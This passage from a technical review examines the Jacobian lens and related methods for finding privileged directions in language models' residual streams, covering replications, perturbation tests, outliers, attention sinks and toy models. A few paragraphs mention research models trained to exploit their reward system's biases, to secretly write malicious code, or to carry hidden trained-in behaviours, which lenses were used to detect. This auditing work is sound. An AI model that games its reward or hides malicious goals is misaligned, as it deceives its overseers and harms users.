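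This argument predicts a working memory but doesn't connect it to the vocabulary. Many models split 22 into two digit tokens, yet a model that calculates 22 may well have one direction for it. The J-lens works only to the extent that the directions for stored concepts overlap with the directions that make the model output particular words. Nanda thinks they do overlap, because a model sometimes outputs what it has stored, and training may then pull the two kinds of direction together. He therefore treats the J-lens as a useful approximation and writes, "I don't see anything canonical about this approach". He also expects its errors to matter more for interventions than for reading. Ablating an inexact vector removes only part of the concept, and steering along that vector also moves the activation in irrelevant directions.

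Theoretical work supports the view that the lens isn't canonical. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) shows that two models can behave identically on all their usual inputs and still have different J-lenses. Suppose activations in a two-coordinate stream always have the form (a, 0) or (0, b), equally often, and the output is a + b. Among activations of the form (a, 0), only the first coordinate varies, so the model's behaviour on its usual inputs doesn't determine how the output would respond to the second. The Jacobian there is (1, c), where c could be any number. Similarly, the Jacobian at (0, b) is (k, 1), where k could be any number. Their average is ((1 + k)/2, (1 + c)/2), which can point in any direction. Training presumably limits c and k in a real network, but the network's ordinary behaviour does not determine them. The paper proposes keeping only the part of each Jacobian that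 acts along directions in which activations actually vary.

*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) describes how the averaging favours directions whose effects grow from layer to layer and stay consistent across positions and contexts. Such directions can explain any share of the activations' variance, so the J-space's small share in Claude is not evidence for or against its special role.

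### The 6 percent in Llama

An independent researcher fitted a J-lens to layer 53 of Llama 3.3 70B and computed vectors for concepts such as "elephants" and "secrecy". The top 200 directions of the Jacobian accounted for 6.1 percent of these vectors' squared length. The researcher took this as a replication of the 6 to 7 percent figure for Claude.

The two numbers measure different things. The 200 directions in Llama were the same for every concept, and the calculation could add or subtract any amount of each, so they span an ordinary subspace. Gurnee and colleagues chose 16 J-lens vectors from the whole vocabulary for each concept and allowed only non-negative weights.

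The results expected by chance also differ. Llama's stream has 8,192 dimensions, so 200 random directions would hold 200/8,192 of a vector's energy, or 2.4 percent. Sixteen random directions fixed in advance would hold only 0.2 percent, but the best 16 chosen separately for each concept from 128,000 random directions, about the size of Llama's vocabulary, would hold about 3 percent. The top 200 directions in Llama therefore hold about 2.5 times as much as expected by chance, and the match with Claude is a coincidence.

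The advantage over chance shrinks as the subspace grows. The top 2,000 directions held about 30 percent of the energy, compared with 24 percent for random ones, and the top 4,000 held 53 percent, compared with 49. (The write-up also gives 50 percent for 1,076 directions, which can't be the same quantity.)

The researcher then took the parts of a concept vector inside and outside the subspace, scaled them to the same length, implanted each separately, and asked the model what it detected. With the boundary at 200 directions, the model never named the concept from the inside part but named it about half the time from the outside part, the opposite of the result in Claude. With the boundary at 2,000, it named 80 percent of concepts from the inside part and none from the outside part.

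The researcher settled on 2,000 after trying several values, so the second result is weaker evidence than it looks. A subspace that takes up a quarter of the stream is also very different from a sparse combination of 25 J-lens vectors. The researcher also tested joining the inside part of one concept to the outside part of another. The model named a concept in only 3 of 12 trials. All three times it named the concept that supplied the inside part, which would happen by chance one time in eight.

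One result bears on the circularity objection. On neutral text, the outside part raised the log-probability of the concept's word by an average of 14 to 21 nats, but the model did not report the concept. If this holds up, reporting a concept as a thought requires more than a strong push towards its word. The test would need repeating with more concepts and a boundary fixed in advance.

### Pushing the model until it responds

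*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) developed a test of privileged directions that doesn't depend on words. In superposition, each active feature also registers weakly along others, and a model that computes with these features has to filter out those small amounts. A push in a random direction in a stream of 4,096 dimensions typically puts only about 1/64 of its length along any one feature, so it should have little effect until it becomes large. A push along a feature's own direction puts its full length on that feature, so it should have an effect at a much smaller size.

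The J-lens selects vectors for their effect on the output, so an early response alone would be poor evidence for them. The test therefore takes pairs of directions and compares each pair with mixtures of its two directions.

1. Turn an activation gradually towards a direction, keeping its length the same, until the activations near the end of the network change by more than a set threshold.
2. Do the same for another direction, and for mixtures of the two.
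3. At the point where each mixture crosses the threshold, express its two components as fractions x and y of the push that each direction needs alone.
4. Find the exponent p for which xᵖ + yᵖ = 1 fits the results best.

If only the overall size of the push matters, p is 2 and the points lie on a circle. An equal mixture then needs a push of length 1, the same as either direction alone. If each direction has its own independent threshold, the points approach a square and an equal mixture needs a push of length 1.41. In general, the required length is 2^(1/2 − 1/p).

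Measuring each direction in its own units removes any advantage from being sensitive, so the circularity objection has less force here.

The table gives median exponents for Gemma 2 9B and the extra push that an equal mixture would need. The contrastive directions are differences between average activations on matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The random differences use unrelated prompts. MELBO searches for directions with the largest effect on later layers.

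| Type of direction | Median p | Extra push for an equal mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.30 | 4.6% |
| SAE features | 2.19 | 3.1% |
| MELBO | 2.16 | 2.6% |
| Principal components | 1.97 | −0.5% |
| Random differences | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Random | 2.02 | 0.3% |

The differences in exponent are small, but the median for contrastive directions stayed between 2.11 and 2.50 across six models and many changes to the method. The random differences are a particularly good control because they share the general statistics of real activations and lack only a common concept. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also argue that the true exponents are probably higher, since a contrastive direction only approximates the real feature. In a toy network with known features, the exponent p was between 3 and 3.4 for the true feature directions, but between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity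 of about 0.8 to them.

At Nanda's suggestion, Ferreira da Silva applied the test to J-lens vectors at layer 36 of Qwen 3.6 27B, using 100 pairs of Chinese words. Contrastive directions showed the exponent above 2 that marks feature directions, but the J-lens vectors did not. He concluded that J-lens directions are not aligned with the model's features and that the model's error correction does not privilege them. The result lowered his trust in the J-lens, and also in the test, because the J-lens otherwise seems to work well.

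J-lens vectors could still point roughly towards the right features despite this result. When the researchers tilted contrastive directions in Gemma towards random ones, the exponent fell steadily to 2. A J-lens vector that contains a real concept direction plus a lot of estimation error could therefore fail the test and still change the model's answer in a strong swap.

The choice of Chinese words reveals another weakness. They were used because the test requires pairs of directions that are nearly at right angles, and only one English pair had a cosine similarity below 0.1. Random directions in Qwen's 5,120-dimensional stream typically have a similarity of about 0.014. The vectors for different English words evidently have much in common, and the shared part can't be specific to any one word.

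The test has limits. In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found directions with high exponents that did not otherwise behave like features, so an exponent above 2 seems necessary but not sufficient for a direction to be a feature. Something other than error correction could also explain the model's tolerance of small pushes. For example, later layers might return any unusual activation to the region where activations normally lie. Even so, the result is the most direct evidence so far against treating individual J-lens vectors as the model's own units.

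### A failed replication on GPT-2

*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* compares the J-lens with the logit lens, which skips the Jacobian, on two models with 124 and 355 million parameters. The J-lens was worse at recovering the model's next token in all 11 layers tested in the smaller model and in 22 of 23 in the larger one. It was also worse at predicting the few tokens after that, by 8 to 9 nats in the smaller model. Fitting the lens on 150 texts instead of 30 made little difference.

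This is weak evidence against the J-space, because the J-lens also predicted the next token poorly in Claude. Its strength there was finding unstated intermediate steps, which the GPT-2 study did not test. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, according to the post. The poor predictions of later tokens are harder to dismiss, since J-lens vectors are supposed to capture words that the model may output later.

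The study also shows how extreme coordinates can distort a lens. Leaving out the first 32 tokens of each text when fitting the J-lens improved the median rank of the correct token in early layers from 8,320 to 408. With only the largest 1 percent of the Jacobian's entries kept, the J-lens seemed to beat the logit lens in 7 of 11 layers. But its top predictions across 60 prompts included only nine different tokens, all filler such as commas and spaces. The remaining entries came from two of GPT-2's known outlier dimensions. Such a lens can score well by always predicting common tokens, much as the outliers in Pythia-12B favoured "the".

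*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) uses the J-lens and the logit lens to look for prompts on which Minerva-7B, an Italian model, holds an answer but suppresses it. The J-lens did slightly better, finding 25 such prompts in the middle layers, while the logit lens found 21. The paper concludes that the J-lens is mainly useful for reading activations, not for changing them.

### Lenses that may come closer

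The original J-lens gave mostly meaningless results in the first third of Claude's layers. Either those layers held no concepts that the model could put into words, or the method was too crude to find them. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* gives good evidence that the method's crudeness is at least part of the reason.

The R-lens changes the backward calculation through the network. A common nonlinearity, SiLU, multiplies its input z by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on z. At z = −2, the factor is 0.12 and the output is −0.24. The ordinary derivative there is −0.09, so a small increase in z lowers the output, but raising z all the way to 0 raises the output to 0. The R-lens treats the factor as a constant, so it uses 0.12, which is the average slope between −2 and 0. It makes similar changes where the network normalizes a vector or multiplies two numbers together.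 This stops some errors from building up over many layers, but the result is no longer the exact effect of a small change.

On the word "Jordan" in a sentence about Michael Jordan, the R-lens showed "basketball" at layer 4 and the J-lens only at layer 20. Across five kinds of task, the R-lens found the expected concept more often than the J-lens in every model except the smallest of each of two types, and its advantage grew with model size. On 30 two-step questions, removing the R-lens vector for the intermediate step reduced accuracy more than removing the J-lens vector in nearly all models. However, removing a vector removes whatever part of the activation lies along it, and the size of that part may differ between the lenses.

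Other variants change the averaging. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that a few pairs of positions supply most of the Jacobians' energy, and proposes discarding the rest as noise. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, describe the J++-lens of Ayonrinde and Lindsey, which combines the R-lens's approach with separate averages for eight clusters of activations. The J++-lens weights these averages so that it shows known intermediate steps on practice problems, which partly explains any success on similar problems. Petrowitsch and colleagues ran a fairer test by searching for hidden behaviours trained into a model, a task the lens was not fitted to. When they used the lenses to interpret changes in the model's weights, the J++-lens ranked a word for the hidden behaviour higher than the J-lens did in 11 of 12 settings.

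The template lens, which Gurnee and colleagues proposed for longer words, doesn't use Jacobians at all. For each word w, *Template lens* computes

t = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

Here μ_w is the average activation when the model is about to output w, μ is the overall average, Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. Suppose the difference between the averages is (2, 1), and the two coordinates vary independently with variances of 100 and 1. If we ignore λ, t is (0.02, 1). The lens relies almost entirely on the second coordinate, because a difference of 2 is small for a coordinate that usually varies by about 10.

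*J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides templates for 13,174 words and phrases in Qwen 3.6 27B, including "ice cream" and "New Zealand". However, templates can pick up anything that tends to accompany a word, whether or not the model uses it to produce that word. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) instead extends the J-lens to longer expressions.

These methods can give different vectors for the same word in the same layer, as expected if none of them is canonical. Running the perturbation test on R-lens and template vectors for the Chinese words already tested in Qwen would help show which come closest to the model's features. Exponents above 2 for those vectors would suggest that the J-lens failed because its estimates were noisy. If these vectors also failed, it would be more likely that directions tied to words are not the units that the model's error correction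 protects.

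## Do small and toy models reproduce what large models show?

Nobody knows the correct internal structure of large models such as Claude or Llama, so researchers who find a special direction in one cannot check it against a known answer. They can do this with toy models, which are small or artificial enough for people to work out what they should contain. As with large models, nobody knows the correct structure of small models trained on ordinary text, but researchers can train them many times and change one factor at a time. How well toy or small models represent large ones depends on the kind of privilege being studied.

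### A toy model with no special axes

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to squeeze many features through a narrow layer and then recover them. The input x lists the strengths of n features, most of which are zero at any one time. A matrix W compresses the list into m hidden numbers, where m is smaller than n, and its transpose Wᵀ expands it again:

h = Wx

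x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction in which the network stores one feature. The vector b holds one learned offset per feature. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x′, giving more weight to more important features.

How a toy network stores five features in two hidden dimensions depends on how sparse the features are. If they are dense, the network stores the two most important ones at right angles and drops the other three. If each is absent 80 percent of the time, it stores four features as two pairs of opposites. At 90 percent, it stores all five as the corners of a pentagon.

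Nothing in the training objective fixes which way the pentagon points. The output depends on W only through WᵀW, and for any rotation R,

(RW)ᵀ(RW) = WᵀRᵀRW = WᵀW

Every rotated pentagon therefore has exactly the same error. This is the rotation argument for the residual stream in miniature.

The argument fails if the hidden layer has a ReLU, so that h = ReLU(Wx). With two features and two hidden neurons, the network recovers both features perfectly if each has its own neuron. Rotating W by 45 degrees stores the features along (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71) instead. The linear network still recovers both. With the ReLU, the first feature is still recovered because both of its hidden values are positive. But the ReLU turns the second feature's hidden values from (−0.71, 0.71) into (0, 0.71), and the output is 0.5 for each feature when it should be 0 and 1. Turning W back towards the axes removes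 this error, so training favors lining features up with neurons. Even then, a network with many sparse features may put several of them in one neuron.

Elhage and colleagues list the residual stream among the representations without a privileged basis, so the linear version of the toy model is the one that corresponds to it. That version predicts that feature directions will have a definite arrangement relative to each other but a random orientation relative to the coordinates. The prediction of random orientation fails in most trained transformers, where a few coordinates take extreme values.

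The toy model lacks the features that probably produce large outliers. One matrix writes to h and its transpose reads from h once, with no normalization and no stack of layers sharing the stream. In the transformers with built-in rotations, a single layer's own axes were only slightly privileged, and large outliers appeared only when many layers shared the same axes. The axes of a network with one write and one read should therefore be only slightly privileged, even under Adam. Training the linear toy model many times with Adam and with gradient descent, then comparing the orientations of W, would test this with little compute.

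Width also affects which features a model stores. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses the same equations but makes all the features equally important. Depending on the data and the width m, the network with the lowest possible error may store only some of the n features. Up to m stored features can all be at right angles, but more than m must overlap. A direction found in a large model may therefore be missing from a small one only because the small one is too narrow.

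### Do outliers need billions of parameters?

*LLM.int8()* (Dettmers et al., 2022) reports that outliers spread abruptly as models grow. Between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, the share of layers with outliers rose from 65 to 100 percent, and the share of token positions with them rose from 35 to 75 percent. Ordinary 8-bit quantization began to fail at about the same size.

Smaller models also have outliers. The 200-million-parameter model in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* had 20 to 60 coordinates per layer with at least one extreme value, and the 12-million-parameter model trained on children's stories reached an excess kurtosis above 100. Even by the strict definition in *LLM.int8()*, a model with 125 million parameters had one outlier dimension, although Dettmers and colleagues had tuned the definition to give that result. The sudden change with model size was in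 how many layers and positions the outliers covered.

A fixed threshold can turn steady growth into such a jump. Suppose a coordinate's typical size varies between layers with a standard deviation of 1, and its average over layers rises by 1 with each step up in model size.

| Average size of the coordinate | Share of layers where it exceeds 6 |
|---|---|
| 4 | 2% |
| 5 | 16% |
| 6 | 50% |
| 7 | 84% |
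| 8 | 98% |

The coordinate only doubles over the whole series, but the share of layers where it passes 6 goes from almost none to almost all, mostly in two steps in the middle. The jump is even sharper under the strict definition, because a coordinate doesn't count until it passes 6 in a quarter of the layers. If ten coordinates grew together in this way, the number of outlier dimensions would go from zero to ten in a single step.

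Dettmers and colleagues also found that the spread of outliers rose smoothly when plotted against perplexity instead of parameter count. Their models came from several developers, so they differed in more than size. Most of Cohere's 6-billion-parameter models had no outlier dimensions even at a lower cutoff, which suggests that training choices can matter more than size.

Quantization may have failed suddenly for a similar reason, since rounding errors do little visible harm until they are large enough to change the model's predictions. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) derives a way for a smoothly changing internal quantity to produce a sharp change in output during grokking, in which a network starts to do well on new examples long after it has memorized its training examples. A sudden change in behaviour therefore need not mean that anything changed suddenly inside the network.

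Outliers seem to become more extreme in bigger models. In the standard designs that He and colleagues trained, average kurtosis was about 61 at 125 million parameters and over 600 at 7 billion. Part of that increase comes from the measure, because kurtosis can't exceed the width of the stream, and a typical 7-billion-parameter model is about five times as wide as a 125-million-parameter one. Models of a hundred million parameters still appear large enough for studying what causes outliers.

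### Attention sinks on an artificial task

Toy models have done best at explaining attention sinks. In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with one to three layers on an artificial task called Bigram-Backcopy. Every sequence opens with a start token. After most tokens, the next token is drawn from fixed probabilities that depend only on the current token. A few tokens are triggers, and the token after a trigger is a copy of the one before it. If "t" is a trigger, "k t" is followed by "k".

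An attention head is therefore useful only at a trigger, where it has to attend to the previous position. Everywhere else, anything it copies is noise, but its attention weights must still add up to 1. In the trained models, the head put nearly all of its attention at these positions on the start token, whose value vector (what the head copies from it) had shrunk almost to zero. This nearly turns the head off. If 95 percent of the attention goes to a vector of length zero, the head's output is at most about 5 percent of its usual size.

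Guo and colleagues explain this as two tendencies that reinforce each other. Once the start token gets a little more attention than other tokens, training shrinks its value vector to reduce the noise it adds. The smaller value vector makes attending to the start token less disruptive, so it attracts still more attention.

Massive activations appeared in the three-layer models. When Guo and colleagues replaced the softmax with a ReLU, which doesn't force the attention weights to sum to one, the attention sinks vanished. Replacing Adam with gradient descent removed the massive activations but left the sinks. This result is one of the better matches between a toy and a large model, because Park and colleagues' 1.4-billion-parameter model, trained mostly with Muon, also had attention sinks without outliers.

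Guo and colleagues also tested a prediction from the toy task in Llama 2 7B. They found a head in the middle of the model that attended to the first token on encyclopedia text but became active on computer code. Removing it harmed predictions on code much more than predictions on encyclopedia text.

A later paper, *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026), proves that softmax transformers need a sink for some tasks of this kind, where a head must act only when a trigger appears. Intuitively, a softmax head always outputs a weighted average of value vectors, so to output almost nothing regardless of the other tokens, it must put nearly all of its weight on a token whose value vector is near zero.

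The artificial task doesn't explain why the massive activations in Llama 2 7B occupy coordinates 1415 and 2533 rather than two others. Researchers also chose the task's triggers, whereas in a large model they have to discover what switches each head on.

### One coordinate from a toy to GPT-2 scale

One researcher has tried to explain how a particular coordinate becomes special, starting with a network that has no attention or MLP and predicts the next digit in a sequence from the current one. Each digit has two input numbers and two output numbers. To score a possible next digit, the network multiplies each of the current digit's input numbers by the matching output number of the next digit and adds the products. When all the input numbers start at random values around zero, training spreads the solution over both coordinates. When the first input number starts at 10 for every digit, the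 first coordinate learns the overall frequencies of the digits and the second coordinate's output numbers stay at zero.

The gradient explains the difference. Each example changes the weight between a coordinate and a digit's score in proportion to the example's error times the coordinate's value. Suppose the score for the digit 9 is too low in ten examples, each with an error of 1. If the first coordinate is 10 in all of them, the changes to its weight add up to 100. If the second coordinate is 1 in half of them and −1 in the other half, the changes to its weight cancel. Training therefore corrects the error through the first coordinate's weight before the second coordinate's weight has changed.

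The researcher then followed the same process in a language model of about GPT-2's size, with 11 layers and 768 coordinates.

1. The token for "the" makes up 3.4 percent of the training text. In its random starting embedding, the most extreme value happened to be −3.72, in coordinate 275. This helped pull the average of coordinate 275 over the text down to −0.22, one of the most lopsided in the model.
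2. The output weights start at zero. On the first training step, tokens that often follow "the" received negative weights in coordinate 275, while most of the vocabulary received positive ones. The tokens with negative weights included many of the most common.
3. On the second step, MLP neurons learned to push activations towards the common tokens, which meant pushing coordinate 275 further down. About 98 percent of activations moved that way.
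4. Nearly every position now had a negative value there, so the next round of training strengthened the pattern.

After 600 steps, an activation entirely along coordinate 275 made the model predict words at roughly their overall frequencies. Neurons could make the model's predictions less confident by moving this coordinate one way and more confident by moving it the other. Coordinates 360 and 573 had related effects, one at the start of a document and the other in the middle of a word. The best mixture of coordinates reproduced the word frequencies almost perfectly, with a loss of 7.73 against a minimum possible 7.66.

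This is much like what Macocco and colleagues found in the last layer of Pythia-12B, where outliers push predictions towards common words. It also suggests that luck in the starting embedding of a very common token determines which coordinate becomes the outlier, something Adam doesn't explain.

The toy network supports that answer only weakly, because the researcher broke the symmetry by hand by setting the first coordinate to 10. In the language model, the starting embeddings were Gaussian, and the −3.72 entry accounts for less than 2 percent of the squared length of the vector for "the". Under gradient descent, the component that the text shares because of "the" would lie along that whole vector, which mixes all 768 coordinates. Something must concentrate it in coordinate 275, and the obvious candidate is an optimizer that scales each coordinate separately. The study did not test a rotation-equivariant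 optimizer.

The evidence for the account also comes from observing training without intervening in it. A direct test would swap the starting values of coordinates 275 and 400 for "the" alone and check whether coordinate 400 takes over the role of coordinate 275. The BERT models that Puccetti and colleagues trained give some reason to doubt the account. All three began with the same weights, yet the most important outlier was in a different position in the model whose training text had flatter word frequencies. But flattening the frequencies also changes which tokens are common enough to start the process, so this result doesn't rule the account out.

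### The same solution in different orientations

If the axes are arbitrary, two training runs should be able to reach the same solution in different orientations. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, tested small networks on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around to 0 when they reach 97. MLPs trained from different random seeds used different coordinates, but their hidden representations matched after a rotation. These representations did not match those of networks trained on another task or on random labels. Without that comparison, the match would be weak evidence, because a flexible enough rotation can make many pairs of representations look similar.

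The match is in the hidden layer, where each neuron squares its input and the architecture favours the axes. Rotating that layer would change what the network computes, so these networks, unlike some pairs of transformers, are not rotated copies of each other. They arrange their inputs in the same pattern but divide it among their neurons differently.

Mehendale and Chopra also measured how many directions a solution needs. In a one-layer transformer of width 128, they cut each weight matrix down to its strongest directions and found the fewest they could keep while changing the outputs by no more than 10 percent. Each matrix needed 27 to 53 directions before the transformer began to generalize, and 8 to 13 afterwards. The effective rank of the MLP's input weights fell fastest about 900 steps after test accuracy reached 95 percent, even though the models reached that accuracy at very different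 times. Forcing a low rank from the start didn't help, and 15 of 20 runs with a rank limit on the embedding matrix never generalized. The small subspace therefore resulted from the solution rather than causing it.

Their MLP shows how testing only accuracy can make a subspace look smaller than it is. By the end of training, 89 of the 128 directions were enough to keep its accuracy, and at an earlier stage 65 were enough. Keeping the outputs within 10 percent took 122 to 127. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores highest, so if the right answer leads by 0.5, each score can shift by 0.2 without lowering accuracy. Similarly, when Claude kept its accuracy on multiple-choice tasks after the removal of its most active J-lens vectors, its scores may have changed more than its accuracy did.

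A toy transformer can also hold a subspace whose meaning is known exactly. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) describes one- or two-layer transformers that predict the next step of a random walk on a grid that must reach a set endpoint after 20 steps. The walker's position and the time are enough to predict the rest of the walk. A linear probe could read these quantities from the residual stream just after attention.

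The researchers trained separate models for walks with one endpoint, with two possible endpoints and with obstacles. They compared the models using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how closely the patterns of similarity within two sets of vectors match, regardless of rotation. A score of 1 means the patterns are identical. The scores were between 0.95 and 0.97 just after attention, but fell sharply after the MLP, which turned the shared map into predictions for each kind of walk.

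Recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, predicted the walks equally well but had no separate stage that held the map. A network this small can therefore form a representation that many later computations could use, but the task alone doesn't guarantee that it will.

### Which J-space effects grow with size?

The smallest model in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* was Claude Haiku 4.5, which is far larger than any model discussed so far in this section. Several effects were weaker in Haiku. Swapping an intermediate step changed its answer in 54 percent of trials, compared with 70 percent in the two larger models. When the researchers asked models to think about something while copying an unrelated sentence, the concept tended to appear in the J-lens more often in larger models. Removing J-space activity made Sonnet and Opus describe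 their experience in more mechanical terms, but Haiku's text became incoherent before any such change appeared.

Three models from one company are too few to establish a trend, and the first result is no higher for Opus than for Sonnet. Gurnee and colleagues found a working J-space in a model trained only to predict text, so the J-space doesn't depend on the later training that turns a model into an assistant. They don't know when it forms or whether it forms gradually.

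Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, studied a much wider range of models, 23 language models from 160 million to 32 billion parameters. They calculated how similar each model's J-lens vectors for 1,456 words were to one another, then used CKA to compare these similarity patterns between models from different families. The CKA score averaged 0.50 in the first layer and 0.78 in late layers. Shuffling the words reduced it to 0.002. Agreement rose with model size up to about 1 billion parameters and then levelled off.

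A single rotation can also map J-lens vectors from one model to another. Murphy and Brostow fitted the rotation on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others. The rotated vectors had 92 percent of the steering effect of vectors mapped by the best unrestricted linear map. The models therefore share the arrangement of these directions much more than the coordinates that hold them, as expected from the symmetry of the residual stream.

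These results show that J-lens vectors have a similar arrangement in models of very different sizes, but not that small models reason with them. The unembedding vectors alone, with no Jacobian, give a score of 0.64, so most of the agreement comes from how models arrange their output words. Murphy and Brostow also matched language models with image classifiers trained without text. After a rotation, a language model's vector for an object raised the classifier's score for that object, even for objects left out of the fitting. An image classifier has no concepts ready to be put into words, in Gurnee and colleagues' sense. The shared arrangement probably reflects which things resemble each other, which a network could learn without a workspace.

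(Murphy and Brostow use "J-space" for the arrangement of all the J-lens vectors. Gurnee and colleagues use it for sparse combinations of them, so a high score in one study doesn't carry over to the other.)

### J-lens tests on small language models

Among published comparisons of the J-lens and logit lens at the very bottom of this size range, the J-lens clearly lost only in the GPT-2 replication. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the gap widened from the 124-million-parameter model to the 355-million-parameter one, but in its results the gap narrowed. For the next five tokens, the J-lens was worse by 8 to 9 nats in the smaller model and by 5.0 to 7.3 nats in the larger one. The gap that widened was the one between near and distant tokens within the larger model. Two models are too few to establish the direction of a trend, and neither comparison tested for the intermediate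 reasoning steps that the J-lens is meant to find.

Interventions may also need different settings in small models. Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens*, an online tool that applies the method to open models, offers ready-made lenses for 36 models with up to 70 billion parameters. Its developers noticed that swaps easily overshoot in smaller models and that limiting them to fewer layers gave the intended result. If researchers use a large model's settings on a small one, they could break the model and wrongly conclude that it has no J-space. If they adjust the settings until the swap works, they give the small model an advantage. Choosing the number of layers on one set of questions and testing on another would avoid both problems.

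### A transformer whose hidden variables are known

*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* includes the most direct test of the method on a toy model. The researchers generated sequences from three hidden dials. At each step, a dial follows its usual course with probability λ and otherwise jumps to a random position. Only some tokens reveal where the dials are, so a model must keep track of them in between. The best way to track them is known exactly, and two-layer transformers with a 128-dimensional residual stream learned to predict the tokens about as well as optimal tracking allows.

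The theory says that the average Jacobian favours directions with large, lasting and consistent effects on the output. For dials that stay still between jumps, only the size of the effect differs. If a token reveals the dials with probability ε, the size is

a = λr / (1 − r), where r = λ(1 − ε)

With ε = 0.5 and persistences of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, the sizes are about 0.53, 0.74 and 0.86. The strongest direction of the Jacobian should therefore track the most persistent dial, the second strongest should track the second most persistent, and so on. Every trained transformer showed this order.

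The researchers next gave the dials equal persistence but different turning speeds. A fast dial pushes later predictions one way and then another, so averaging over positions cancels much of its effect. As predicted, the slower dials came first in every run at the first layer and in all but one at the second. In a third experiment, the previous token could reverse the meaning of the current one. The predicted order held again, but the results were noisier, and several directions tracked other things, such as whether the current token revealed the dials.

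The J-lens can thus recover known hidden variables without being given them in advance. This is good evidence that it works as a measuring tool, but much weaker evidence for a workspace, because the transformer produced an orderly set of directions even though it only tracks three dials and has no obvious use for a workspace. The experiment also used the strongest directions of the Jacobian, whereas the J-space consists of sparse combinations of vectors for particular tokens.

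The transformers trained on grid walks would make a useful contrast. They have only four possible outputs, one for each direction of travel, so the J-lens would have only four vectors. None of these stands for a position on the grid, although the model tracks position. A researcher using only the J-lens would see "left" or "up" and could miss how the model represents position. A large model may well represent concepts that have no single token, and testing the lens on a toy model would show how badly it fails in that case.

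One commentator has proposed a benchmark that would test the J-lens on both toy networks and language models. To test the claims about reasoning, the benchmark would need tasks in which a network must compute an intermediate value but never output it. It would also need networks that reach the same answers without computing that value, for instance by memorizing the answers. If a method reported the intermediate value in both kinds of network, its results would reflect assumptions built into the method rather than what the networks computed.

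### Planting a direction on purpose

Researchers can also train a model to put a concept in a chosen place, so they know in advance where it should be. In one recent project, small transformers learned colour-mixing equations such as "red + blue = purple". There were 216 colours, and the residual stream had 64 dimensions, with vectors that always had length 1. When the models were trained normally, each colour ended up nearly at right angles to every axis. The researchers then added two penalties during training. One pulled activations from equations labelled "red" towards the first axis, and the other pushed all activations away from it.

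Red moved to the first axis, reddish colours moved part of the way, and the other colours kept their positions relative to that axis. Accuracy stayed within 0.02 of the ordinary model's. Only about 0.12 percent of the training equations carried the label, and some of those labels were on nearby colours. Both penalties were necessary because the first alone moved the other colours along with red. The project has not yet tested whether deleting the first axis stops the model from handling red.

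A planted direction is a positive control, a case where a test for privileged directions should succeed. Average kurtosis would be a weak test here. A vector exactly along one of 64 axes has a kurtosis of 62, but if only one colour in 216 is pure red, the average over colours rises only from about 2.9 to 3.2, which a researcher could easily mistake for noise. Checking the highest values for each coordinate separately would reveal the planted axis immediately.

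Rotating the trained model would make the control more informative. The rotated model would still compute the same function, but red would lie along a mixture of all 64 coordinates. A test for functional directions should still find red, but a test for special coordinates should find nothing. If a method gives the same answer before and after the rotation, it cannot be measuring the coordinates.

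Researchers can more easily train a known behaviour into a large model than a known feature direction. Gurnee and colleagues used the J-lens on a model trained to exploit the biases of its own reward system and on another trained to write malicious code. On ordinary prompts, the lens showed words such as "reward" and "bias" in the first and "secretly" and "trick" in the second. The researchers could check these words against what each model had learned to do. But they did not know in advance which directions the training had changed, so these models can't show whether the J-lens vectors are accurate. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim had a stricter control for their perturbation test, a toy network with known feature directions, and found clearly higher exponents for the true directions than for approximate ones.

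### What a match or a mismatch can prove

When a toy model shows the same effect as a large one, its ingredients are enough to produce that effect, but the large model may produce it in some other way. We can be more confident that the cause is the same if changing the same thing in both models gives the same result. Attention sinks come closest to meeting this standard. Relaxing the softmax reduces them in both toy and larger models, and training without the usual form of Adam can eliminate massive activations in both while leaving sinks in place. The explanation for coordinate 275 doesn't meet the standard yet, because no one has moved the starting value that supposedly began the process.

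A single small model can refute a universal claim about transformers, even if it doesn't closely resemble a large one. One transformer with 12 million parameters and strong outliers is enough to refute the claim that outliers require billions of parameters, and one model that learns well without outliers is enough to refute the claim that every transformer needs them.

A mismatch is harder to interpret. The linear toy model has no preferred axes and trained transformers do, so the cause lies in something the toy model leaves out. Researchers had to experiment on real transformers to identify it. When a large model shows an effect that a small one doesn't, as may be the case with the J-space in GPT-2, there are at least three possible reasons. The small model may never have developed the structure, it may have had too little room for the concepts tested, or the lens may fit it badly.

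Testing models of different sizes trained on the same data would help separate these possibilities. The Pythia family, which ranges from well under 1 billion to 12 billion parameters, would suit this test. Each model would need questions it can answer, since a failed swap is uninformative if the model never computed the intermediate step. The results should also include the change in the new answer's log-probability, because a count of successes alone could make a J-space that grows steadily with size look as if it appeared all at once. For example, a swap that raises the new answer's probability from 1 to 30 percent still counts as a failure if another answer remains more likely.

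## What evidence should a claim of privileged directions require?

Many disputes so far have centered on a missing or badly matched control. The right control depends on the kind of privilege claimed.

| Claim | Comparison it needs | Explanations the comparison can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Some coordinates have unusual statistics | The same activations after a random rotation | A pattern that any set of axes would show |
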